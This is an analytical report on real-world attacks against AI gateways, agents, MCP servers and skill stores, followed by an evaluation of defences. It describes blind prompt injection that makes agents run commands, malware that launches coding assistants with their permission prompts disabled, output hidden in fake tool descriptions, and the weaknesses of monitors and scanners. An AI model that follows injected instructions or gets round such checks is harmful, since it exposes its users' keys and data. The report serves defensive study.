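AI providers can see the requests that reach their models, including those sent with stolen customer keys, but usually not how attackers got the keys. They also have no record of what attackers do with models the attackers run themselves. Providers' reports therefore tend to cover attackers' use of AI. For instance, the February 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group deals mainly with attackers who used AI for reconnaissance, deception and writing malware.

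### Scans, official lists and surveys

A scan of the internet or a package registry can produce a rate because it starts from a known total. Shriki found that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways accepted a default key or required no login. The study of malicious skills examined 98,380 skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

The first rate counts gateways that a stranger could have entered, whereas the second counts skills that attackers had published. Nobody knows how many strangers entered the gateways. Scans also miss anything that appears and disappears between them. The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were on PyPI for under three hours, so a weekly check would probably have missed them.

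Official lists cover only some attacks. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue when the flaw has a CVE number, a known remedy and evidence that attackers have exploited it or tried to. The catalogue doesn't count victims, and many attacks on AI systems could never appear in it because they use weaknesses that have no CVE number, such as a stolen OAuth token or an unchanged default key.

Surveys can only capture what respondents have noticed. For Wiz's *AI Threat Intelligence*, Wiz and Gatepoint Research surveyed 100 cloud and security professionals about how ready they were to protect AI. Even if the respondents had been picked at random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The survey also asked about preparation rather than attacks, and a respondent whose company has no AI security tools may have no means of noticing an attack.

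Other widely quoted percentages measure AI adoption. According to Wiz, 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software, and 63% run self-hosted models. These figures help estimate how many companies attackers could target, but not how many they have targeted.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is an online decoy system that records what attackers do to it. No employee or customer needs to use it, so nearly every visitor is either scanning the internet or looking for a way in. The owner can also record far more than a company would on a working server.

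Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* points out that researchers still run fewer decoys that imitate AI systems than decoys that imitate older software. Three studies show what the AI decoys can and cannot establish.

#### Wiz: 90 days of attacks on AI services

Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and other AI services, and studied 90 days of records. It saw attacks throughout that time and sorted them into three patterns.

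In the first, attackers targeted the LiteLLM gateway's connections to MCP servers. Some exploited the flaw that CISA listed in September 2026, using made-up one-character credentials to get past the login. Others exploited the command flaw from April by entering a fake MCP server on the page where administrators test a connection. The fake server downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner, then gave the reply a real MCP server would give, so the page reported a successful test.

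Attackers clearly succeeded in using the command flaw against Wiz's decoys, although Wiz had left them open to attack. It was unclear from CISA's earlier listing whether attackers were succeeding with the flaw. Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine it with the Starlette flaw.

Wiz calls the second pattern blind prompt injection. The attacker sends a prompt telling an agent to run a command that looks up a web address the attacker controls. The look-up shows that the agent ran the command, even if the attacker never sees the agent's answer. Wiz recorded this on decoys for LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, a tool for building automated workflows. Successful sessions ended with mining software.

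Wiz inferred the prompts from the programs that ran on the decoys and from published examples of prompt injection, without capturing the prompts themselves. An attacker who exploited an ordinary flaw in the same software might leave similar records. The evidence that attackers ran commands on these decoys is therefore stronger than the evidence that they used prompt injection to do it.

The third pattern is what attackers did after getting in. On LiteLLM decoys, they took the master key from the running program's memory, which required knowing where LiteLLM keeps it. They also asked the model to name itself. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named like the one where Claude Code keeps its settings.

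Wiz shows in convincing detail that some attackers understand AI software. It does not report how many decoys it ran, how many attackers it recorded or how often each method worked, so its study cannot show whether these attackers are typical. They may be a skilled minority, while most attackers try the same few techniques on every server they find.

#### Sekoia: one intruder and one agent

Sekoia described a single intrusion into its decoy Flowise server in October 2026. An intruder can find several things to steal or misuse on a decoy orchestration platform.

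The intruder took the server's credentials, then gave the server's AI agent material from real reconnaissance to try to get its help with attacks. Sekoia owned the agent, so it could read the intruder's requests. Such access is rare, because when someone uses a stolen key from their own computer, the key's owner may see only a bill.

The case involves one intruder on one server, so it cannot show that attackers are "increasingly hijacking" such platforms, as Sekoia says when introducing it. It does show that an intruder may want to use an agent as well as take the credentials stored beside it, and it gives investigators an idea of what to look for in an agent's records.

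#### CrowdStrike: a Claude model in seven regions

In November 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm was stealing credentials from software developers. To learn what thieves did with such credentials, CrowdStrike set up a decoy cloud environment and published credentials for it in a public GitHub repository.

In one case, an intruder used the credentials to find out what the account contained, then tried to run a Claude 3 model in seven of the cloud provider's regions. Cloud companies don't offer every model in every region, and a customer may have permission to use a model in only some of them. The intruder was probably looking for a region where the request would work.

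CrowdStrike describes an attempt but does not report how many credentials it planted or how many other people tried them. The worm had not stolen these credentials, and anyone searching GitHub for secrets could have found them, so the intruder may have had no connection to the people who ran the worm.

A later test suggests that the intruder's behaviour was not an isolated case. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of decoys that offered fake cloud credential files. On August 29, 2026, one decoy gave 17 sets of Amazon credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds, somebody had tried them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and asked for the cheapest model available. Over six days, the same operator took 53 credentials using six machines rented from Google's cloud.

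On the last day, the request to Bedrock came from a machine that had never contacted any of the decoys. The planted credential connected the theft to this attempt to use it, which in ordinary logs would have looked like the work of an unrelated visitor.

Researchers can also hide planted credentials in prompts. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake credentials to popular AI services between July and November 2026. Outsiders later visited the addresses and used the fake Amazon credentials. Dragos found evidence that attackers had broken into providers and that companies supplying models through marketplaces had read customers' prompts without permission. The two million in the headline is the number of prompts Dragos sent, not the number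 of secrets strangers used.

### Why the largest decoy counts shrink

Researchers often report how many requests or sessions their decoys received, and these numbers can be very large. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" on decoys that imitated Ollama between October 2025 and January 2026.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* reports that 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, came from a single search, in which two internet addresses probed more than 70 kinds of connection to AI models over 11 days. GreyNoise identified another campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, that tried to make servers contact outside machines. It thought bug bounty hunters might be responsible.

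*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) gives a better idea of what visitors want. Starting in late October, Lenhard's company, Vectoral, ran 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and vLLM, another program for running models. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

About three quarters of the 426,832 requests were only checks of what was there, such as which models a server offered or which version it ran. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, ever sent a prompt for someone else's model to write something, though that is still a large number for one month. Counting every request as an attack would therefore mostly count inventory checks.

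Some visitors to a decoy are not attackers. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy model server that somebody had added to a service offering free access to AI models. The decoy then received a genuine coding-agent session, including earlier conversation and file contents. The agent's user was probably closer to being a victim than an attacker.

Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, recorded AI agents searching for API keys in LiteLLM and Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source attack tool. The researcher in the WorkOS case was also using ARTEX. A record of ARTEX on a decoy therefore shows that an AI agent attacked an AI system, but does not identify who started the attack or why.

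Careful placement of decoys can settle some of these doubts. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes spreading them over several cloud providers and regions. A visitor who tries all of them is probably scanning the whole internet, while one who returns to only one decoy may have chosen it.

### Where "more than 90 organizations" came from

CrowdStrike's press release of February 24, 2026, announcing its annual threat report, describes attackers "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" (CrowdStrike, 2026). This figure counts organizations, so it doesn't show how many separate attacks occurred or whether the tools were corporate chatbots and assistants.

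The report's number comes from one campaign and counts only CrowdStrike customers. The company responded at more than 90 customers whose systems were running malicious code from the Nx packages of August 2025. The code prompted developers' own coding assistants to search for secrets.

It is also unclear how many of those customers had an AI tool that did what the attackers wanted. Some affected machines may have had no assistant installed, and some assistants refused the request. A company in either situation would still count towards the 90, because it would have run the malicious code.

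In another way, the number is too low, because it leaves out anyone who installed the packages but was not a CrowdStrike customer, as well as customers who dealt with the problem themselves. "More than 90" is a reasonable minimum for the number of companies the Nx malware reached. It is a poor estimate of how many companies suffered a successful prompt injection, and a worse one of how often attackers try it.

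### What rose by 89%

The 89% rise CrowdStrike reports is in attacks by people who use AI, perhaps to translate a phishing email or write a script, so the victims may have no AI systems.

CrowdStrike reports, for example, that the ransomware group PUNK SPIDER used Google's Gemini and probably DeepSeek to write scripts for stealing passwords and destroying evidence. CrowdStrike counted 198 intrusions by the group in 2025, up 134% from the year before, which implies about 85 in 2024. If PUNK SPIDER is one of the groups behind the 89% figure, it contributed about 113 extra intrusions, and these would count even if the victims used no AI.

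The 89% rise in CrowdStrike's report is in attacks by groups known to use AI, which may include attacks in which a group used none. The press release obscures this distinction by calling them "AI-enabled attacks". The figure also doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because a successful group might adopt AI and also hire more people, buy more stolen passwords or work harder.

The press release also misstated another figure from the report. According to the report, attackers exploited 42% more flaws before public disclosure in 2025 than in 2024. In the release, this became "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure". An increase from 50 such flaws to 71 would be 42%, whatever share of all flaws they made up. A journalist with only the release could not have noticed the error.

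### Why the counts do not add up to a rate

To know whether attacks on AI systems are becoming more common, researchers need both the number of attacks and the number of systems attackers could have reached. Most published counts include only the number of attacks. CrowdStrike's 90 customers would be 90% of those using Nx if 100 customers used it, but only 0.9% if 10,000 did.

The missing number matters because companies are installing AI software so quickly. Censys found that the number of LiteLLM servers on the internet rose 97% in the nine months to July 2026. If attacks on them had risen 89% over the same months, a security company could truthfully advertise that attacks had nearly doubled, even though the average server would have faced about 4% fewer attacks than before.

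Some counts are also hard to interpret because of the units they use. CrowdStrike reports that criminals using the Cerber ransomware broke in through Langflow and distributed "hundreds of ransom notes". Ransomware often leaves a copy of its note in every folder it encrypts, so hundreds of notes could come from a handful of servers.

#### One group under several names

Adding up several companies' lists of attackers would count some groups more than once. CrowdStrike alone tracks 281 named adversaries and another 150 unnamed groups or clusters of activity.

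Published accounts also disagree about the type of attacker. SC Media blames the Drift thefts on ShinyHunters, a criminal group, but CrowdStrike could not determine the thieves' origin or motive. CrowdStrike had seen no attempt to make money from the data, and thought the long stay in Salesloft's systems and the interest in technology and security firms looked more like a state's work. A count of attacks by motive could therefore list the same thefts as crime, spying or unknown, depending on the source.

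#### Sellers of protection

Most of the research on attacks against AI comes from companies that sell protection against them. Wiz ends its decoy study with a list of its products, Vectoral runs decoys to improve its fraud detection, and the foreword to CrowdStrike's report presents the company's platform as the answer to the dangers it describes. These commercial motives affect which observations the companies publish and how they word the headlines, though they don't make the observations false. A company that ran decoys for three months and saw little of interest would have less reason to write about it.

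In tests run by different people, CrowdStrike's planted credentials and hrbrmstr's decoys both attracted thieves who tried to run an AI model. This agreement makes the finding more reliable than either test would be alone, at least for cloud credentials left in public view.

#### Attacks that ordinary logs miss

Some attackers try to leave few records. On Wiz's decoys, the miner deleted its installation folder after starting and kept running in memory. Some attackers hid the results of their commands in the description of a fake tool, where they looked like normal MCP traffic. Others kept their malicious code on Pastebin, a public site for sharing text, so an application's log of incoming prompts would contain only an instruction to fetch it.

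Logs can also contain false information. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes scanners that search websites for leaked secrets while identifying themselves as AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect public web pages. The thief that hrbrmstr recorded used between 43 and 473 false identities in each run. An administrator who trusted the names in the log might mistake these scans for crawling by AI companies.

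CrowdStrike warns that organisations have limited knowledge of what their AI systems are doing and that attackers will exploit this. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article, argues that most companies would not know if someone attacked their AI, because they aren't looking. Its evidence is an actor who queried several kinds of decoy for access to OpenAI, Gemini and Claude models. This confirms that somebody was searching for access, but not that companies were missing actual break-ins.

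Some attacks must be missing from the published record, since investigators keep discovering intrusions months after they began. This makes low counts unreliable, but nobody has a sound way to estimate how many attacks are missing, so the lack of records doesn't justify any particular higher count.

### How MITRE ATLAS classifies the attacks

Cases are easier to compare when investigators use the same terms for the same methods. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, ATLAS is organised into tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting in or stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. It also has tactics that apply only to AI, such as gaining access to a model.

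Six of the cases described earlier fit under ATLAS techniques as follows.

| Case | Closest ATLAS technique | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through flaws in LiteLLM | Exploit Public-Facing Application | The same method against any web server |
| Poisoned LiteLLM releases | AI Supply Chain Compromise | A poisoned update to any program |
| Theft from Uber's storage with a vendor's login | Valid Accounts | The same method with any stolen password |
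| LLMjacking | AI Model Inference API Access | Using a stolen account for any paid service |
| Mini Shai-Hulud's changes to assistants' settings | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Adding malware to a computer's start-up programs |
| EchoLeak | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect | SQL injection, loosely |

A single attack usually involves several techniques, so counts of techniques exceed counts of attacks. EchoLeak, for example, began with prompt injection but also needed a way to send data out. ATLAS includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real incidents, so a technique's inclusion doesn't show that criminals use it.

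ATLAS and ATT&CK also have different uses. Anthropic used ATT&CK to sort the activity of 832 banned accounts because it wanted to know what people had used AI to do. An investigator studying a hijacked assistant would want ATLAS. Investigators need both for many cases, including Nx, where the attackers poisoned an ordinary package and then sent instructions to an AI tool.

### A new class of threat, or familiar attacks on new software?

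CrowdStrike's report contains support for both views. In the foreword, the company's chief executive writes that AI has introduced "a new dimension of risk" because attackers now target the AI systems that companies depend on. Later, CrowdStrike's analysts write that the threats arising from companies' use of AI are "not fundamentally novel", although they give defenders more to protect.

People who consider these attacks a new class of threat can cite evidence from Wiz's decoys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that attackers are adapting their methods to AI systems instead of scanning them like any other web service. They know where a gateway keeps its master key and how to make an agent reveal that it has followed their instructions. CrowdStrike's analysts add that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent effectively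 has a malicious insider.

Those who think these attacks are not new can point to how the attackers got in and what they did next. They stole passwords, exploited unpatched flaws and installed mining software, as criminals did long before companies used language models. Criminals have also spent years writing tools for particular products, such as popular databases and website software. The tailored tools on Wiz's decoys show that attackers now think AI servers are worth the effort, which is important but doesn't make this a new kind of attack. Even hrbrmstr, who calls the rapid use of stolen credentials on AI models new, notes that the false identities behind the thefts are an old tactic.

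One way to test the two views is to ask whether an attack would still have worked without AI in the product. The Drift thieves needed only tokens, and the attack on Klue was much the same without any AI function. The ransomware that arrived through Langflow could have arrived through any program with a similar flaw. The Nx malware kept stealing tokens when an assistant refused to help. By this test, most confirmed losses came from familiar attacks, even where the stolen material was a model key or a record of AI chats.

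Prompt injection fails the test because it works only if a model treats somebody else's text as an instruction. Unlike most web server flaws, that weakness cannot be removed by installing an update. The case for calling prompt injection a new class of threat is therefore strong in principle, but the evidence of real attacks is thin. That evidence is mainly Nx, the attack on Cline and Wiz's inference from its decoys. In none of these did the attackers use an everyday business assistant to steal a company's data.

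## Which defences would have stopped these attacks?

Most of the confirmed losses came from poisoned packages, stolen credentials and unpatched servers, so the most useful defences are largely ordinary security measures. Each blocks a particular step in an attack, and attackers have already found ways around several.

### Keeping poisoned packages out

#### Fixed versions

A company that had pinned LiteLLM to an exact version before March 24 would not have received the poisoned releases that day. To do this reliably, a project needs a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages install, and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file is altered. PyPI warns that a plain list of version numbers is not a lock file, because it has no checksums.

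PyPI recommends pinning software to a commit hash, an identifier that always refers to the same code, rather than to a version tag. Pinning to a tag would not have protected Trivy's users, because the attackers moved the tags to different code.

A team eventually has to choose a new version, because never updating leaves every old flaw in place. It can still install a poisoned release if it updates while one is available.

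#### A waiting period for new releases

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. A one-day cooldown would have kept out the poisoned releases of LiteLLM (in both March and October), axios, Cline and Telnyx. Telnyx's were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, and the others for about eight hours or less.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the effect of waiting before installing new releases on 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. The other five presumably stayed up for longer than a day. The sample comes from public write-ups, so it leaves out undiscovered attacks, against which a short wait would be least useful.

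The wait must also be strict. According to the technology blogger Robert, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has applied a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. Santos-Grueiro found that, under this default, pnpm still installs a release less than 24 hours old when no older one fits the project's requirements.

In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider agrees that waiting to install new versions would have prevented exposure to the LiteLLM releases, but treats Trivy as a different case. A tool that checked only a version's age could have accepted the code behind Trivy's moved tags because it appeared old.

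A waiting period works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. A developer discovered the LiteLLM malware by investigating why their computer stuttered after they installed it. If everyone had waited a day, nobody would have noticed that symptom, and detection would have depended on researchers and automated scanners that examine new packages. Waiting gives them more time but doesn't improve their ability to recognise malicious code.

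Willison (2026) lists seven package tools that added or improved support for waiting periods between September 2025 and February 2026, including npm and pip, the standard Python installer. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, can also impose a waiting period. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found that only 135 (9%) had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, most commonly seven days. None of the 135 had abandoned it completely, which suggests that teams find the delay tolerable once they have chosen it.

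GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026). Changing the default is probably more effective than advising projects to wait, since most of the projects Tanaka's team studied had not changed the setting.

#### Waiting for updates and patching fast

The delay that keeps out a poisoned release also holds back security fixes. For flaws with public proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit them, CrowdStrike reports that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups linked to China launched attacks within 24 hours of a flaw's disclosure.

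Suppose a fix for Larkmoor's gateway and working attack code both appear on a Monday. With a seven-day wait, Larkmoor would install the fix the following Monday. If attackers followed the pattern in CrowdStrike's figures, most of the attacks would have come by the first Wednesday.

The 88% figure is for the timing of attacks that CrowdStrike saw, not the share of flaws that attackers exploit or the share of attempts that succeed. The 48 hours begin when the attack code is released, which may be days or weeks after the fix.

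The fix for LiteLLM's database flaw came out on April 18, and Sysdig logged the first attempt to exploit the flaw on April 26. A company that waited three days before installing updates would have had the fix on April 21, and one that waited seven days would have had it on April 25, a day before the first attempt. A ten-day wait would have delayed the fix until April 28, two days after the first attempt.

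Companies can reduce the conflict by letting security fixes skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, do this by default, as PyPI notes. But this works only if the tool can identify a release as containing a security fix. The warning about LiteLLM's database flaw did not reach GitHub's main advisory database until April 24, so a tool relying on that database would have treated the update as routine for six days.

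A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates but install announced security fixes immediately, especially on servers that outsiders can reach. Larkmoor would still need someone to read the security notices for its few most exposed programs, which would take much less staff time than checking every update.

#### Install scripts

Some packages include scripts that run automatically during installation. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, blocks these scripts unless the project's developers have approved them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. This would have stopped the Nx malware from starting during installation, unless the developers had already approved Nx's scripts.

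Legitimate packages that need to compile part of their code on the user's machine also fail to install until a developer approves them. A developer who approves everything to get a build working again loses the protection.

Blocking scripts was not enough by itself. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes how a package fetched directly from a code repository could run its own code during installation even with scripts turned off. Version 12 of npm therefore blocks these packages by default too.

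The change would not have helped LiteLLM's users, because LiteLLM is a Python package. An attacker can also avoid the block by putting malicious code in an npm package's main program, where it runs when someone starts the program.

#### Publishing credentials

PyPI's Trusted Publishers system is an alternative to the long-lasting credentials that UNC6780 used against LiteLLM. It lets a registered build job publish releases by proving its identity with a short-lived token.

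LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted Trusted Publishers after the attacks. This did not prevent another poisoned LiteLLM release in October, after an attacker gained control of the project's GitHub repositories. Someone with that much control can often run the approved build job instead of stealing a credential from it.

Short-lived tokens also failed against DUSTMAKER, which copies them during the build. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar case from September, in which a compromised npm package had valid evidence that it came from the approved build process.

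According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), outsiders could have hijacked packages by claiming repository names that the packages still trusted. GitHub now cancels a package's link to a repository after 48 hours if nobody has validated it.

Staged publishing is a stronger protection. The build job uploads a release, but the public cannot install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Malware like DUSTMAKER could still prepare a poisoned release but could not publish it alone. But a maintainer might approve the release without looking closely, and an attacker who took over a maintainer's account, as at axios, might be able to provide the second factor.

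Every release then needs a person, which is awkward for projects that publish several times a day. Robert points out that trusted publishing works only with the large build platforms, so maintainers who publish from elsewhere still need long-lasting tokens. The strongest protections are optional for now, though from around January 2027 GitHub plans to stop tokens that skip the second factor from publishing npm packages directly.

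Users can also check how a release was published. An optional pnpm rule blocks a version that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. For example, it would block a release uploaded by hand if the project had previously used an approved build job.

Santos-Grueiro found that the rule blocked 1.6% of installations of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 blocked installations. The rule could assess only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a larger survey, because the others had no earlier evidence to compare. It flagged 17 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, but in 15 of those cases the attackers could have used the access they already had to add evidence and pass the check.

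InfoQ reports that developers disagree over whether package authors should sign their releases instead, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. Critics of GitHub's approach call waiting periods a crude substitute for signatures. Others reply that a compromised build system will sign a malicious package too. The attacks with valid attestations support that reply, but they are weaker evidence about signatures made with a key kept off the build system.

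GitHub has also stopped jobs started by untrusted outsiders from writing to a project's shared build cache. This closes the route that UNC6780 used in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign and has little downside for most projects.

### Protecting gateways and orchestration servers

After its three investigations, Microsoft advised companies to treat AI gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores". In security, Tier 0 means the systems that control access to everything else, such as the server that manages every employee's login. For a gateway, this means installing patches quickly, requiring a login on every page, having few administrators and not exposing management pages to the internet.

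Restricting access to the management pages would probably have made the most difference. The LiteLLM and Kestra attackers most likely got in through services they could reach from outside the company's network. If the servers had accepted connections only from inside it, outsiders could not have exploited the flaws, even before the company installed the updates. Remote staff would have needed a private connection to the network. This restriction would not have stopped malware that was already inside a LiteLLM package.

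Microsoft also recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store, which releases them only to approved programs and can record each request. The LiteLLM attackers read keys from environment variables, and the Kestra attackers read the variables of neighbouring programs. A secret store would have made both thefts harder. But a gateway must obtain a key to use it, so an attacker who controls the gateway may be able to request the key or copy it from memory. The store would not have protected keys from the RAGFlow hook, which copied them as users typed them in.

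Spending limits reduce the loss after someone steals a key. Microsoft suggests giving each team its own virtual key with a limit, so a thief with Larkmoor's support key could spend only the support team's budget. A thief who gets the provider's key can bypass the gateway and its limits, so the company also needs a limit on its account with the provider.

A usage limit works best for a company with steady use. A limit high enough for METR's largest experiments might never have stopped the thieves who used its key. A tight limit could stop Larkmoor's assistant from working when customers needed it most, such as when a delivery failure prompted an unusual number of questions.

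Microsoft advises blocking outgoing traffic to every destination except those a server needs. In the LiteLLM and RAGFlow cases, this could have prevented the malware from sending keys to the attackers' servers. It could also have stopped the mining software on the Kestra server from contacting the service that coordinated its work.

Maintaining a list of permitted destinations takes effort, because a new tool or provider won't work until someone adds its address. Attackers can also send stolen data through destinations on the list. The Nx malware published stolen data on GitHub, which few software teams could block, and EchoLeak sent data through an approved Microsoft address.

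### Limiting agents and connected services

Narrow permissions can stop a theft even when a model follows an attacker's instructions. If Larkmoor's assistant could open only records linked to the sender's email address, a stranger who asked for Dana's address would get nothing. But the assistant also couldn't open the records of a customer who wrote from a new email address, so somebody at Larkmoor would have to handle that request.

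A company can require a person to approve actions with serious consequences. Larkmoor might let its assistant answer questions but ask an employee to approve refunds or changes to a delivery address. In Reco's test on Salesforce, a salesperson who read the draft could have stopped another company's deals from reaching the attacker. Approval offers little protection if employees receive hundreds of requests a day and accept them all.

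The check must also be outside the agent's control. The Nx malware launched coding assistants with their permission prompts turned off, and the planted hooks ran without involving a model. EchoLeak needed no visible action for an employee to refuse. At Bunq, the harm was the misleading message itself, so a customer would have seen it before there was anything to approve.

For SaaS connections, restricting OAuth tokens is more useful than adding login checks for employees. Salesforce customers would have blocked the thieves if they had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's listed IP addresses. They would have had to update the list whenever the vendor changed its servers, and the restriction would not stop an attacker who sent requests from the vendor's own systems.

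Companies also need to decide who can approve a new connection. Vercel could have required an administrator's permission before an employee gave Context.ai's product access to a work account. Companies could regularly review existing connections and remove those that nobody uses. At Klue, such a review would probably have found the leftover credential that the attackers apparently used.

These measures would have helped less at Fireworks AI, because Notion's connection served a real purpose and Notion had sent the vendor the chats that were stolen. Notion's contract with Fireworks was not enough to protect the chats. Sending less data, or removing passwords and names first, would have been better protection.

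### Watching what MCP servers do on the network

A malicious MCP server can work exactly as described while stealing data in the background. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether network traffic would reveal such servers. They inserted 29 kinds of attack into the tools of 139 real MCP servers without changing the tools' descriptions or outputs, then recorded the traffic as an agent used them.

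Scanners that read the tools' descriptions found almost none of the attacks. Language models that reviewed the agent's requests and the tools' answers did no better, because the attacks left no trace in either.

Models that reviewed the traffic caught many attacks, but they also flagged harmless tools, at rates ranging from 26.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 34.4% for GPT-4.1. At the lower rate, a company with 200 harmless tools would have to investigate 53 false alarms.

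ShieldNet, the researchers' own system, decrypts the traffic on the agent's machine, turns it into a list of events, and passes the list to a small model trained to detect attacks. It flagged 2.2% of harmless tools and scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On three kinds of attack left out of its training, it scored between 0.949 and 0.982.

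About 95% of the test cases were malicious, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach than in an ordinary company. The false-alarm rate is a better guide to daily use. ShieldNet raised a false alarm on 0.8% of recorded tool uses, so a company whose agents used harmless tools 10,000 times a day could expect about 80 false alarms. The same team built the test and the detector, and a trial on ordinary company traffic might give a different rate.

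ShieldNet made normal interactions take about 21% longer. Its decryption also creates another place where an intruder could read the agent's keys and data.

The test covered only tools that run on the agent's own machine and attack over the network every time the agent uses them. It left out remote MCP servers, purely local damage such as deleted files, and attacks that wait before acting. The postmark-mcp imitation might also escape detection, because it added a hidden recipient to an email the agent was already sending and so needed no separate connection.

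### Scanning skills before people install them

ClawHub now has VirusTotal scan every skill published there. Google Threat Intelligence Group says a tool called Code Insight looks for malicious code, unauthorised network activity and unsafe instructions. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of such scanners. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and 27 from the scanners' own test files. The researchers generated the other 3,214 with a language model to cover attacks that are rare in practice, and kept only those whose harmful behaviour they confirmed by running them with an agent.

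| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, whole test | Real-world malicious skills caught | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 92–96% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |

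Sentry's real-world range is an estimate based on its results for the four most common types of attack.

VirusTotal did well on the real-world skills because most delivered ordinary malware, often by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials by other means. It would probably catch most skills like those in ClawHavoc, but could miss one that tells an assistant to send API keys to an outside server as "maintenance".

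VirusTotal's results are hard to apply to ClawHub for two reasons. The harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's security screening, so VirusTotal may already have removed some of the ones it was likely to flag wrongly. Guo and colleagues also describe the service they tested as a scan by many antivirus engines, while ClawHub uses Code Insight's analysis, so ClawHub's scan may catch more malicious skills than the table suggests.

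False alarms matter because malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of the skills they examined as malicious. Among 10,000 skills with that rate, Sentry's scanner would catch nearly all 16 malicious ones but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. VirusTotal would flag about ten harmless skills. It would catch 14 of the malicious skills if they resembled the real-world sample, but only three or four if they resembled the whole test set.

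A public store cannot block 2,300 useful skills to stop 16 harmful ones, but it could use a sensitive scanner to choose which skills a person should review. A company that needs only 20 skills could review them all itself. Combining different kinds of scanner did not solve the problem in Guo and colleagues' test, because the combinations that caught nearly all the harmful skills also flagged most of the harmless ones.

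### Official guidance

Government guidance supports both routine updates and a faster route for urgent fixes. Cyber Essentials, the certification scheme backed by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), requires companies to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of release. CISA's deadlines for US federal agencies vary by flaw and can be as short as three days, as with LiteLLM's database flaw. In its 2022 patching guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to plan separately for routine updates, emergency updates and temporary protection when no update is ready.

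A seven-day wait would fit within the NCSC scheme's limit but would miss a three-day CISA deadline that began on the day of the fix. For LiteLLM's database flaw, CISA's deadline began 20 days after the fix. Fourteen days is too slow for a flaw in an internet-facing gateway if attack code is already public, so NIST's advice to plan temporary protection is especially useful there. That could mean taking the gateway's management pages offline for a few hours.

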